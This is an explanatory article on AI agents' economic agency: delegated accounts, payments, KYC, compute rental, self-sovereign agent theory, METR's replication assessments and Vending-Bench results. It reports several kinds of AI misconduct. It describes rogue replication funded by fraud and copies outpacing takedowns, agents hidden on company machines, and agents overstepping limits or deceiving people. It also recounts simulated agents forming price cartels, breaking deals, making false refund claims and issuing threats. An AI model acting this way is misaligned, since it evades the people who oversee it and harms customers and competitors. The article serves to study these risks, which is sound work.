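# Economic agency of AI systems: obtaining money, accounts and computing power

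## What an agent needs to hold money, open accounts and rent computers

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. For example, a chatbot can list venues for a conference, while an agent can also write to them, compare their replies and pay a deposit. Economic agency is an agent's ability to earn, hold and spend money, to open and keep accounts, and to buy services and computing power. Retailers and payment companies study it because they expect agents to become buyers. AI safety researchers study it because an agent that can pay its own expenses needs fewer people to agree to what it does.

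No major legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so almost every account an agent uses today legally belongs to its sponsor, the person or company whose name, money and accounts the agent uses. Permission for the agent to act through the sponsor's account is called delegated access. The word "agent" can mislead here because lawyers have long used it for a human who does business on behalf of someone else, the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists usually model two parties, the user and the program, whereas the law of agency also covers the third parties the agent deals with and whether they know that a principal exists. Banks, shops and hosting companies are third parties in this sense, and many of the practical difficulties start with them.

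### A small website, step by step

Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an agent to put a small website online at its own web address. The agent needs an email address, an account with a hosting company, a way to pay and a server to run the site.

An agent needs a mailbox first, because nearly all sign-ups, password resets and account recovery go through one. *Agent Onboarding*, a guide from AgentMail, which sells mailboxes for agents, describes three levels of access. An agent can sign up and get an inbox immediately without a human, but that inbox can only receive messages. If the agent supplies a human's address, it can send that human up to ten messages a day. Once the human passes back a six-digit code, the agent can also write to other people and send up to 100 messages a day, with at most three different recipients in the first hour and ten in the first week. That human is the obvious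 person to hold accountable for the messages, although a working email address proves little about who they are.

A mailbox that can only receive email is enough for many sign-ups, which require only a click on a confirmation link. Telnyx (2026), a telecommunications provider, announced in June that agents without a mailbox now get one at sign-up, so they can read the confirmation link themselves and get an API key, the secret string a program uses to identify itself to a service. Clicking the link shows that the applicant controls an inbox, but it isn't evidence that a person is behind it.

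Opening the hosting account used to require a human at a sign-up page. At the end of April, Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and sells domain names, opened its sign-up to agents through a protocol it designed with the payment company Stripe. The bakery owner signs in to Stripe, which vouches for the owner. If the owner's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the owner approves the agent's access through OAuth, a common standard for giving a program access to an account held with another company. If there is no account, Cloudflare immediately creates one and returns credentials for the agent. The owner must accept Cloudflare's terms of service.

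Although Cloudflare announced that "agents can now be Cloudflare customers", the legal customer is almost certainly the agent's owner, because the account is under the owner's email address and the owner agreed to the contract. Stripe's documentation lists a setting for unattended runs that accepts providers' terms without a prompt. With that setting, the owner consents only by having set the agent up that way.

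This kind of delegation at least leaves a record. South (2025) wrote *Identity Management for Agentic AI* for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, and warns there that agents often act indistinguishably from their users. If a host sees only the user's password, it cannot tell afterwards whether the user or the agent took an action. South wants agents to be identifiable as agents and to prove what their users have allowed them to do.

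Stripe gives Cloudflare a token in place of the card number, so Cloudflare can charge the owner without the agent ever handling the card details. Stripe sets a default limit of $100 a month with any one provider. According to Stripe, the limit applies to each provider separately, so the more than sixty providers in the catalogue could in theory charge over $6,000 a month between them.

A spending limit does not stop an agent from buying the wrong thing. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) relays a viewer's observation that, in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asked for the address superseal.club and the agent took superseal.cc. The agent's choice of supplier also deserves some suspicion, because Stripe's documentation includes instructions for coding agents to check Stripe's catalogue before telling a user to sign up anywhere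 by hand. The bakery owner might have preferred a cheaper host outside the catalogue. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a similar loyalty problem, in which the company deploying an agent can steer it to benefit the company over the user.

The bakery may not need to buy a server separately, since the hosting account includes machines to run the site. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still required a human to create the account and manage the credentials when InfoQ reported on the protocol in May 2026, so the agent could not have rented a server from them on its own. Once the owner has set up the account, an agent with delegated access can start and stop servers.

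An agent may get more access than anyone meant to buy. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) imagine a task that permits an agent to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The price, order and receipt are all correct, but the machine comes with administrator credentials and access to outside networks. A refund would return the money but leave the credentials working. Their tests use constructed cases, so they show that a spending limit can miss this problem but don't measure how often it happens.

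How an agent pays partly determines who bears the loss from a bad purchase. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) distinguishes electronic transfers from credit card purchases under US rules. A consumer who gives an agent the credentials for a transfer is presumed to have authorised it, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. A credit card purchase counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds the consumer's intentions too. But the cardholder can still dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that were not delivered as agreed.

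Whether the contract with the seller binds the buyer is a separate question. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, produced a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that states may adopt. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. An optional Article 8 gives relief only where that person could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the person did not expect it. A registrar selling superseal.cc has no reason to suspect a mistake, so under these rules the bakery would probably have to keep and pay for the wrong address.

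Banks have not agreed on who is liable for what AI agents do with customers' accounts. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six banks, including Bank of America and ING, published principles describing the allocation of liability as "unclear and inefficient". Some US institutions hold customers responsible if they let outside agents into their accounts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. The nominee declined to tell a Senate committee who should be responsible for an unauthorised transfer.

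### Identity checks, payments and rented machines

Through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a bank or other provider establishes who a customer is, both before and during the business relationship. Governments require them mainly to hinder money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. A bank that knows its customers can refuse people on a sanctions list, notice when a student's account starts to receive a trading company's income, and tell investigators who owns an account. The checks are designed for people and companies, and an agent has no birth certificate or registered office. Businesses outside finance usually have lighter duties, and many rely on the banks' checks, because a hosting company that accepts cards can usually assume that a bank has identified the cardholder. KYC establishes who owns an account, but a different person or program may operate it day to day.

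When someone pays by card, the merchant asks the cardholder's bank for the money through a card network. The bank can decline, and the cardholder can later dispute the charge. A self-custodied wallet is a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by whoever holds its secret key. To pay from one, the holder signs the transfer with the key, and the computers that keep the currency's shared ledger record it. As with cash, no bank can refuse or reverse the payment. Such payments often use a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. A program can hold a key as easily as a person can. For this reason, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats these wallets as a necessary component of an agent that runs independently, and adds that nobody can disable one at the level of the underlying protocol. However, the companies behind the largest stablecoins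 can freeze coins at a given address, and exchanges that turn coins into bank money generally carry out KYC.

Compute is computing power, here mostly rented processors that can run an AI model. A cloud provider owns buildings full of computers and rents out parts of them over the internet, by the second or by the month. Customers control the machines remotely, using credentials. The bakery's site needs only a small part of an ordinary processor, and the agent does not run on that server. The agent's model typically runs on much more expensive chips in a data centre that the model's developer owns or hires. The developer charges for each token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. This charge is the usual form of inference cost, the cost of running a model. An agent with money could keep paying per token for somebody else's model, or it could rent suitable processors and run a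 model that anyone may download. Renting would mean that the owner of the processors, rather than the model's developer, could cut the agent off.

### Four abilities, and who stands behind them

Earning money, spending it, being accepted as a customer and turning money into compute are separate abilities, though talk of agents "making money" or "acquiring resources" tends to treat them as one. To earn, an agent must produce something that somebody will pay for. Spending has become technically simple, as the Stripe token shows, but buying the right thing at a sensible price is still hard. Acceptance depends more on other people's rules than on the agent's skill, so a mediocre agent with a well-documented sponsor is accepted by businesses that turn away a brilliant agent without documentation. Turning money into compute requires a willing seller, free capacity and the skill to configure the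 computers.

An agent can easily have one of these abilities and lack another. The bakery's agent spends money but earns none. An agent with a receive-only mailbox has gained limited acceptance but has no money. A freelance agent might write code that clients would buy but be unable to collect the fee, because the marketplace pays only verified people.

What an agent needs also depends on who backs it. Qu and colleagues rank agents by level of independence. At the lowest level, a sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and means of payment, and can stop the agent by ending the program or revoking its credentials. At the next level, the agent controls its own funds and expects to earn at least what it costs to run. It still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to someone's identity, so closing that account stops the agent even if it has plenty of money. An agent with its own funds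 may therefore still have a sponsor, since someone may have supplied the money and the hosting contract is probably in someone's name.

An agent with no sponsor would keep operating after its operator had lost interest or disappeared, buying what it needs and moving between machines. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the word "orphan" for an agent whose deployer has dissolved, died, hidden their identity or never existed as a legal person. This grouping makes sense in court, since all these cases leave nobody to sue. It is too broad for judging what agents can do, because a hidden deployer may still be paying the bills and giving the orders. From outside, such an agent can look identical to one with no sponsor. The same work describes a difficulty that arises even when the deployer is known: liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal exercises, which could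 reward operators for exercising little.

Qu and colleagues consider agents without sponsors a near-term possibility, but concede that there is limited evidence of any agent supporting itself over an extended period. Almost everything that researchers and companies have observed so far concerns agents with sponsors. The payments industry is also planning for agents with sponsors. In a speech covered in The Tribune's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026), Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described two models that both begin with an identifiable consumer. In the first, the agent helps the consumer to search and the consumer pays. In the second, the consumer authorises the agent to shop and pay within set constraints.

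### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical work describes the conditions under which an agent could support itself, accounting for fees and failed attempts, but doesn't establish whether any real system meets them. Simulated businesses let researchers run the same shop many times with different models, but simulated suppliers don't check identity documents and no real money is at risk. Tests built on paid work measure whether a client would accept the finished job. Because the testers have normally found the job and hold the account themselves, these tests provide evidence about an agent's ability to earn money but very little about whether it would be accepted as an account holder.

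Ventures with real money involve actual customers, suppliers and scams, but each is a single case in which staff can step in when things go wrong. Safety evaluations can test directly whether a model can obtain accounts or compute, though often in a closed environment that lacks some real-world obstacles. Incidents happen in the real world and are recorded only if someone notices them.

Banks, payment networks and cloud providers hold the most data, but it is the hardest to interpret because their records identify an account and seldom who or what was operating it. For example, BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* cites the blockchain analysts Chainalysis for more than 138 million payments triggered by AI systems over x402, a protocol for paying in cryptocurrency. Most were tiny sums for compute or access to models. The figure is good evidence that software often pays for software, but it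 does not show how many of the wallets a sponsor had funded or whether any of the agents had earned what they spent.

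## When an agent could pay for its own running

The theory of self-supporting agents starts with a definition from 2023. The evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which has since become the research non-profit METR, wanted to know whether language models could survive and spread without human help. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, named this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

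- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into additional compute;
- set itself up on new systems, bringing along its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its scaffolding (the program that connects the model to its tools), and improve both;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The definition does not require the agent to escape from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted the threshold to be useful even if somebody had stolen or leaked the weights. Whoever holds the files can then start the agent. They worried that thousands or millions of copies might run for years and spend their income on more copies, faster hardware or training successors. The agents they built in 2023 completed only the easiest of twelve related tasks.

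Making money and buying compute are separate items on this list, and it seems right to keep them separate. Coins buy compute only from a seller who accepts them and has machines free, and an agent that once received a gift of coins has not shown that it can earn more. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) comes close to merging the two items, on the grounds that cryptocurrency is so easy to swap for goods and services that acquiring it is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources. But the 2023 definition also has a gap, because it doesn't set an amount that an agent must make. An agent that earns $5 a day and costs $50 a day to run does make money, yet it would stop running soon after its sponsor stopped covering the difference.

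### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It must have four properties. Operational independence means that it performs tasks without anyone overseeing it in real time. Resource autonomy means that it acquires and spends enough money, compute credits or paid services to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means that it can move or copy itself between providers, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means that it can change its strategies and tools when its environment changes.

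Agents acquire these properties in stages. The bakery's agent, which has a sponsor, is at Level 1, and an agent that pays its costs from its own funds is at Level 2.

A Level 3 agent can also start copies of itself on new machines and hand over its keys, instructions and memory, so that losing one machine no longer matters much. The thing that persists is then a family of copies, which Qu and colleagues call a lineage. They give a simple criterion for its survival:

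λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which working copies come online and λ_takedown is the rate at which providers or authorities remove them. At Level 4 the agent also rewrites its own strategies and code, tests each change, and reverts the ones that make things worse, so its developer could launch it and have no further involvement.

An agent could pay its running costs without having ambitions of its own. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that keep the high-level goal their developer gave them, such as earning steady revenue. A developer could start such an agent for passive income or just out of curiosity.

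### The break-even condition

An agent reaches Level 2 when it satisfies this inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some chosen period, such as a day or a week. "Expected" has its mathematical sense of an average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The right-hand side adds up the costs over the same period:

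- C_inf is the inference cost, meaning the tokens the agent buys or the processors on which it runs its own model.
- C_tool is the cost of outside tools, including other companies' models that the agent calls on.
- C_cloud pays for rented servers and storage.
- C_tx covers the fees on cryptocurrency transactions.
- C_retry is the waste from failures, such as the tokens spent on a job that the client then rejects.

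The categories overlap a little. A call to another company's model could count as inference or as a tool, and the cost of a rejected job includes tokens already counted as inference. Anyone applying the condition has to count each cost only once.

The figures in the following example are invented, and serve only to show how the condition behaves. Suppose that an agent tries five jobs a day. A client pays $100 for each job that they accept, every attempt costs the agent $4 whether or not it succeeds, and the agent has $10 of fixed daily costs such as its server. If p is the share of attempts that clients accept, the daily surplus in dollars is

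5 × 100p − 5 × 4 − 10 = 500p − 30

and the agent breaks even when p is 6%. At that rate it makes almost seventeen attempts for each payment. About $67 of the $100 goes on those attempts and the other $33 on fixed costs.

| Success rate | Payouts lost | Income per day | Cost per day | Surplus per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | none | $12.50 | $30 | −$17.50 |
| 6% | none | $30 | $30 | $0 |
| 10% | none | $50 | $30 | $20 |
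| 10% | half | $25 | $30 | −$5 |

An agent that fails nine times out of ten can therefore make a profit, but only because each failed attempt costs it little. Clients would also have to keep offering it jobs despite rejecting nearly all its work, which most marketplaces with ratings would probably prevent.

The agent with a 2.5% success rate can't pay for its own running by taking on more jobs. Each attempt costs $4 and brings in $2.50 on average, so every additional job adds $1.50 to the loss. To pay its way, the agent would need attempts that cost 50 cents or clients who pay $240.

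In the last row of the table, the agent does the same work just as well but loses half of its earnings because platforms close its accounts before it can withdraw them. Its break-even success rate doubles to 12%. This loss appears in the inequality only as lower revenue, and it is easy to overlook if one estimates revenue from the quality of the work.

An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money. With a 10% success rate and five attempts a day, it has about a one in forty chance of going a whole week without an accepted job, while spending $210. Qu and colleagues therefore assume that the agent keeps reserves. A human business might borrow instead, but few lenders would give credit to an agent that has only a wallet.

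The size of the surplus also limits replication. If starting a copy and giving it a reserve costs $600, an agent with $20 a day to spare needs thirty days to save for one. If providers shut copies down after twenty days on average, each copy saves on average only two thirds of the cost of a successor, so the lineage eventually dies out. A Level 3 agent therefore has to do much better than break even, unless it finds machines it doesn't pay for.

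### METR on rogue replication

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which copies of a model that nobody controls support themselves and multiply. METR assumed that these agents could fund themselves largely through online fraud and acquire processors without a legal identity of their own. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of them, broadly because many sellers and owners have suitable processors and authorities would struggle to find every machine.

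This reasoning is more convincing for survival than for growth. To survive, an agent needs only one supplier at a time and roughly the skills of a competent software engineer. A growing population of agents needs more suppliers, moves more money and leaves more traces for investigators. It would also have far less compute than the leading AI companies, whose newer models would soon outclass it.

METR nevertheless gave the threat a lower priority. The gap in compute is a good reason to do so, whatever weight METR gave it. An agent working inside an AI company already has access to large numbers of processors, so it could cause serious harm without first earning money to pay for them. METR's later work has moved towards such agents. By late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) listed the industry-wide risk of losing control of frontier systems as one line of work, alongside capabilities and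 the monitoring of AI behaviour.

When METR examined GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it tentatively judged that the model was unlikely to be capable of rogue replication, according to the model's system card. METR thought this was true "with some margin" and would probably stay true after another improvement as large as the one from the previous model, o3, to GPT-5. It relied partly on GPT-5's time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, which means the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compared almost the same figure with an estimated threshold of several weeks for autonomous replication.

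That margin has since shrunk, and for some kinds of work it may have disappeared. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents at AI companies completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. The same agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating adversaries. Freelance programming requires little stealth, but an agent needs it to keep its accounts open while platforms look for it. The report therefore suggests that agents are closer to earning their running costs than to avoiding detection long enough to keep operating.

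METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start "rogue deployments", sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It expected robustness to increase substantially within months. METR acknowledges that the companies could withhold information and leave the exercise silently. The conclusion also provides little evidence about whether an agent could cover its own costs, since an agent hidden on a company's machines does not pay for electricity. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, although they often overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish a hard task.

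### Which of the terms anyone has measured

Qu and colleagues name four obstacles to agents that support themselves, including the lack of a comprehensive benchmark that measures revenue and running costs together. Even tests that report a net income may leave out the main costs of running the agent. *EcoGym* (2026), a set of simulated economies, includes a freelancing game that calculates income as total revenue minus a daily charge, a charge for refreshing and a charge for relaxation. The formula leaves out the cost of the tokens the model uses while playing, so a model could finish the game with a healthy balance and still have cost more to run than equivalent work would earn.

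Inference cost is the easiest term to find because developers publish their prices, but how much inference an agent will use is harder to predict. Qu and colleagues cite a reported operating cost of about one dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5 under certain configurations. At that rate, a week of continuous running would cost about $168. They also note that agent frameworks such as OpenClaw may use a very large number of tokens.

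They also cite a LinkedIn post claiming that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned roughly $200 in a week. If that revenue and the running cost given earlier applied to the same agent, $32 would be left for every other cost. But the two figures come from different systems, and a LinkedIn claim is weak evidence. The post also gives revenue without costs. Agents with cryptocurrency wallets are hardly a better guide to steady income, because most rely on one source, typically issuing a meme coin, a token whose price depends mainly on attention.

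Card fees matter most for small payments. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that card processors charge a minimum of around 30 cents plus a percentage, whereas an agent might want to pay a tenth of a cent for a single model call. The fee would be about 300 times the price. Xu concludes that agents need blockchain payments, whose fees can be fractions of a cent. However, an agent can also buy $50 of credit at once and use it gradually, as people do with a prepaid phone, and then the card fee hardly matters. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, consider cryptocurrency's low fees promising for agents but want its supporters to quantify the benefit, which they have mostly not done so far.

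Retries are probably the most important cost and the hardest to estimate, because they depend on the success rate in real paid work. Another obstacle Qu and colleagues list is that agents rarely complete such work to a professional standard. They cite a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, and the example uses that rate for the losing agent.

The third obstacle is reliability over long tasks. An agent builds on its own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its errors, it completes a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time. Agents do catch some of their mistakes, particularly in programming, where they can run the code. This fits METR's finding that agents do best where their work is easy to check.

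The last obstacle is adaptation, because an agent that changes its own instructions or memory to keep up with the market may lose abilities. In the worked example, an update that cut the success rate from 10% to 5% would turn a daily gain of $20 into a daily loss of $5, and the agent might need weeks of results to distinguish this from bad luck. Qu and colleagues doubt that scaling up models will be enough to remove these barriers.

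The inequality leaves out the cost of unpaid human labor. If a person spends an hour a day solving the agent's problems for free, the agent's books can balance even though the business would lose money if that time were counted. Anyone who looked only at the agent's wallet would conclude that it was covering its own costs. Under the definition, however, it would not be self-sovereign, because a human is still taking part.

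### What happens when many agents compete

In the worked example, the client pays $100 however many agents want the job. But Qu and colleagues expect agents that work continuously and replicate cheaply to push down wages for standardised digital tasks, especially entry-level and mid-tier remote programming. They discuss this mainly as a problem for human freelancers. Agents would also undercut one another, which would make the paper's break-even condition harder to meet.

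The agent with a 10% success rate breaks even at $60 a job if it receives everything it earns. If it loses half its payouts to closed accounts, it needs $120. An ordinary company that runs the same model under its own name and keeps its accounts open could charge $65 and make a small profit, but the agent without a sponsor would lose money at that price. Even with cheaper inference, the agent would have to charge twice as much as the company to break even. If an attempt cost $1 instead of $4, the two break-even prices would fall to $30 and $60, and competition would probably pass most of the saving on to clients.

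This is a serious problem for the idea that falling costs will eventually make independent agents viable. Qu and colleagues reply to sceptics that an agent need not be profitable in general or all the time, and that a narrow field or an occasional good period is enough. One niche could support a few agents, but if one agent can find it easily, so can other copies of the same model, and those copies may have sponsors with lower costs. People commission more websites when websites are cheap, so new demand could offset part of this competition, although nobody has measured how much.

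Legitimate companies stay out of some markets because the work is illegal. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent optimising for steady revenue may find that spam or phishing pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. Competition would strengthen the incentive, because it lowers the returns from honest work first. They think training a model to respect legal limits reduces the danger but can't be relied on to remove it.

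### Accounts in someone else's name

Xu writes that everything today's agents do depends in the end on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. If this remains true, even a profitable agent is easy to stop, because that person can withdraw permission and the bank, marketplace or host can close the account.

Qu and colleagues answer that agents can spread across providers and countries and hold their money in self-custodied wallets. Some services already sell model access and cloud machines for cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues conclude that centralised control affects how common such agents are but cannot rule them out. That is hard to dispute, but the harm independent agents could do depends heavily on their number, so keeping them rare could limit much of it. Qu and colleagues anticipate this objection and point to early malware and botnets (networks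 of hijacked computers), which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects. The comparison is only partly apt, because a botnet runs on machines that other people pay for, whereas the agents in the theory have to cover their own costs.

Developers may also prefer to keep some control. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money among an agent's copies. Each copy can keep its own wallet, all of them can share one that the developer set up, or each can pay part of its surplus, as a tax, into a second wallet shared with the developer. They expect the designs that pay the developer to appear first, since these give someone a reason to build the agent. If the copies share a single wallet, the developer can halt them all by withdrawing the funds. The tax gives the developer less power over the copies, but regular payments to one address may help investigators find out who is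 profiting.

An account in a person's name helps control an agent only if that person or the account provider wants to use that control. A developer who profits from an agent has little reason to stop it, and someone hired to hold the account may not know what the agent does. The provider may see nothing unusual until somebody complains. Qu and colleagues therefore suggest that the law should also cover the agent's assets, for example by letting authorities freeze or seize its funds, while the people who enable or benefit from the agent remain liable. Freezing is feasible for money in a bank and for the largest stablecoins, but much harder for a currency such as Bitcoin, because it has no issuer that could freeze the funds.

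## Simulated businesses and markets

Researchers can cheaply study how well an agent earns revenue by giving it a simulated business. The best-known such test is Vending-Bench, made by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that also lets agents run real shops. Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe the first version in *Vending-Bench*. They chose a vending machine because each task is easy (ordering drinks, filling the machine, setting prices, paying a small fee), but doing them all sensibly for months is hard. They also wanted to measure how well models acquire capital, an ability assumed in many scenarios about dangerous AI.

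### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine where it is. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them. If the wholesaler is a real company, a language model writes the reply using facts about it from the web. To place an order, the agent gives a delivery address and an account number to charge, and the goods arrive a few days later. In the first version, a second agent stood in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash.

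A formula simulates the customers. For each product, a language model sets a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Each day, the program adjusts sales according to how the agent's price compares with the reference price. It also accounts for the weekday, season, weather and variety on offer, and adds random noise.

In such a business, an agent that bargains well with its supplier can earn more than one that sets prices perfectly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drink has a reference price of $2, sells ten cans a day at that price and loses 1.5% of its sales for each 1% increase in price. If the agent buys cans at $1 and sells them at $2, it makes $10 a day. Charging the best possible price, about $2.17, adds only 21 cents a day. But if the agent persuades the supplier to halve the wholesale price, it makes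 $15 a day while still charging $2.

### Meltdowns

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and stopped each run after 2,000 messages. The score was net worth, which included unsold stock at its wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with an average of $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. One person, who had no prior knowledge of the task and played for five hours, reached $844.

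Many of the failures began when an agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of a confirmed delivery date, before the goods arrived later that day. The agents often acted as if something had gone badly wrong and stopped running the business instead of waiting or checking again. Backlund and Petersson call this a "meltdown". In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of not delivering goods that had arrived, and eventually gave him one second to pay more than $30,000. o3-mini stopped calling its tools correctly and for about 1,300 messages typed out what it meant to do.

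The evidence that the agents failed because they ran out of memory is weak, although each could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory had filled up, and in a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, a larger memory made the results worse. GPT-4o mini also sold much less when it started with $100 instead of $500, because it had less time to place an order before the daily fee used up its money. Qu and colleagues assume this need for reserves in their theory.

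### Vending-Bench 2

In November 2025, Andon Labs replaced the test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. It simulates a full year and ends early only if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or try a bait and switch, and even the honest ones bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries may be late, a reliable supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

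The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, normally averaged over five runs. Scores from the two versions can't be compared, because in the first version the most successful run had most of its wealth in stock, and only one of the ten runs by the two best models finished with more than the original $500 in cash.

The table gives the highest average at several dates. The two earliest figures come from *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) on Claude World, an unofficial site, and Futurism reported nearly the same amounts. The next two come from Andon Labs' leaderboard. The newest comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' results by the Chinese outlet 新智元.

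| Date | Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |

The July figure is from the test in which each model runs its machine alone, and Andon Labs lists it on the leaderboard for that test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) wrongly attributes it to the version with competing agents. In the competitive round that month, Claude Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator.

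The record has tripled in a year, but the most recent increase is uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, which is less than the margin of $1,074 either way that Andon Labs gives for Astra alone.

Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Claude Opus 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 also did worse than its predecessor. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* partly attributes Opus 4.8's result to its longer reasoning at the highest effort setting. The model wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it had to compress its history more than twice as often and retained less of it.

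Meltdowns no longer seem to determine which models rank highest. Andon Labs says that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by bargaining persistently with suppliers or by finding better ones. The final balance doesn't show which of these an agent did well. *AutoVend* (2026) describes the same problem with final outcomes in general, and measures performance at several vending sites and over time. Other simulations from 2026 cover online shops and a supermarket, but Vending-Bench 2 has the longest public series of scores.

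### The $63,000 estimate

The last column of the table compares each score with Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could earn in a year. Andon Labs took the most profitable product models had found in early runs, a family-size bag of Doritos, and assumed a good player could buy it from suppliers at half price. It also assumed the player would need about two months to work out how sales respond to prices and variety. The result was $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, or about $62,200.

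Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, describes this figure as what a strong human strategy could reach and concludes that models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the figure was calculated rather than achieved in a game, and it relies on the generous assumption of getting half price on every order for ten months. Andon Labs, however, considers the estimate conservative, since an agent could sell more valuable goods than crisps. The estimate is good evidence that much higher scores are possible on the test, but much weaker evidence that people would do four times as well as the best model.

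### Counting the cost of the model

Like the income figure in *EcoGym*, the final balance excludes the cost of running the model, but Andon Labs publishes that cost separately in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428, $1,087 less than Astra, but the gap falls to $381 after fees.

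All three models would easily meet the break-even condition if their simulated profits were real, whereas in early 2025 most models finished with about the $500 they had been given, or less. Inference cost is therefore unlikely to stop an agent from running a small shop at a profit. Wages might well do so, because a person would have to carry goods from storage to the machine every few days, and the simulation charges nothing for that work.

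### Price agreements

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, each agent has its own vending machine at the same location. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores them individually. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

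The agents soon began to agree on prices. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and before long was selling below it. Cartels are prone to this because all the sellers gain if everyone keeps prices high, but each gains even more by undercutting the others. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed price floors and dividing the products between the machines. It also paid customers just $8.54 over six games.

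Earlier Claude models had done similar things, though not consistently. Andon Labs found price cartels, false claims about refunds and pressure on dependent competitors in Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. In Claude Opus 4.8 it found only price-fixing, and less of it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* later reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competitors to start price collusion, and had planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, but Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

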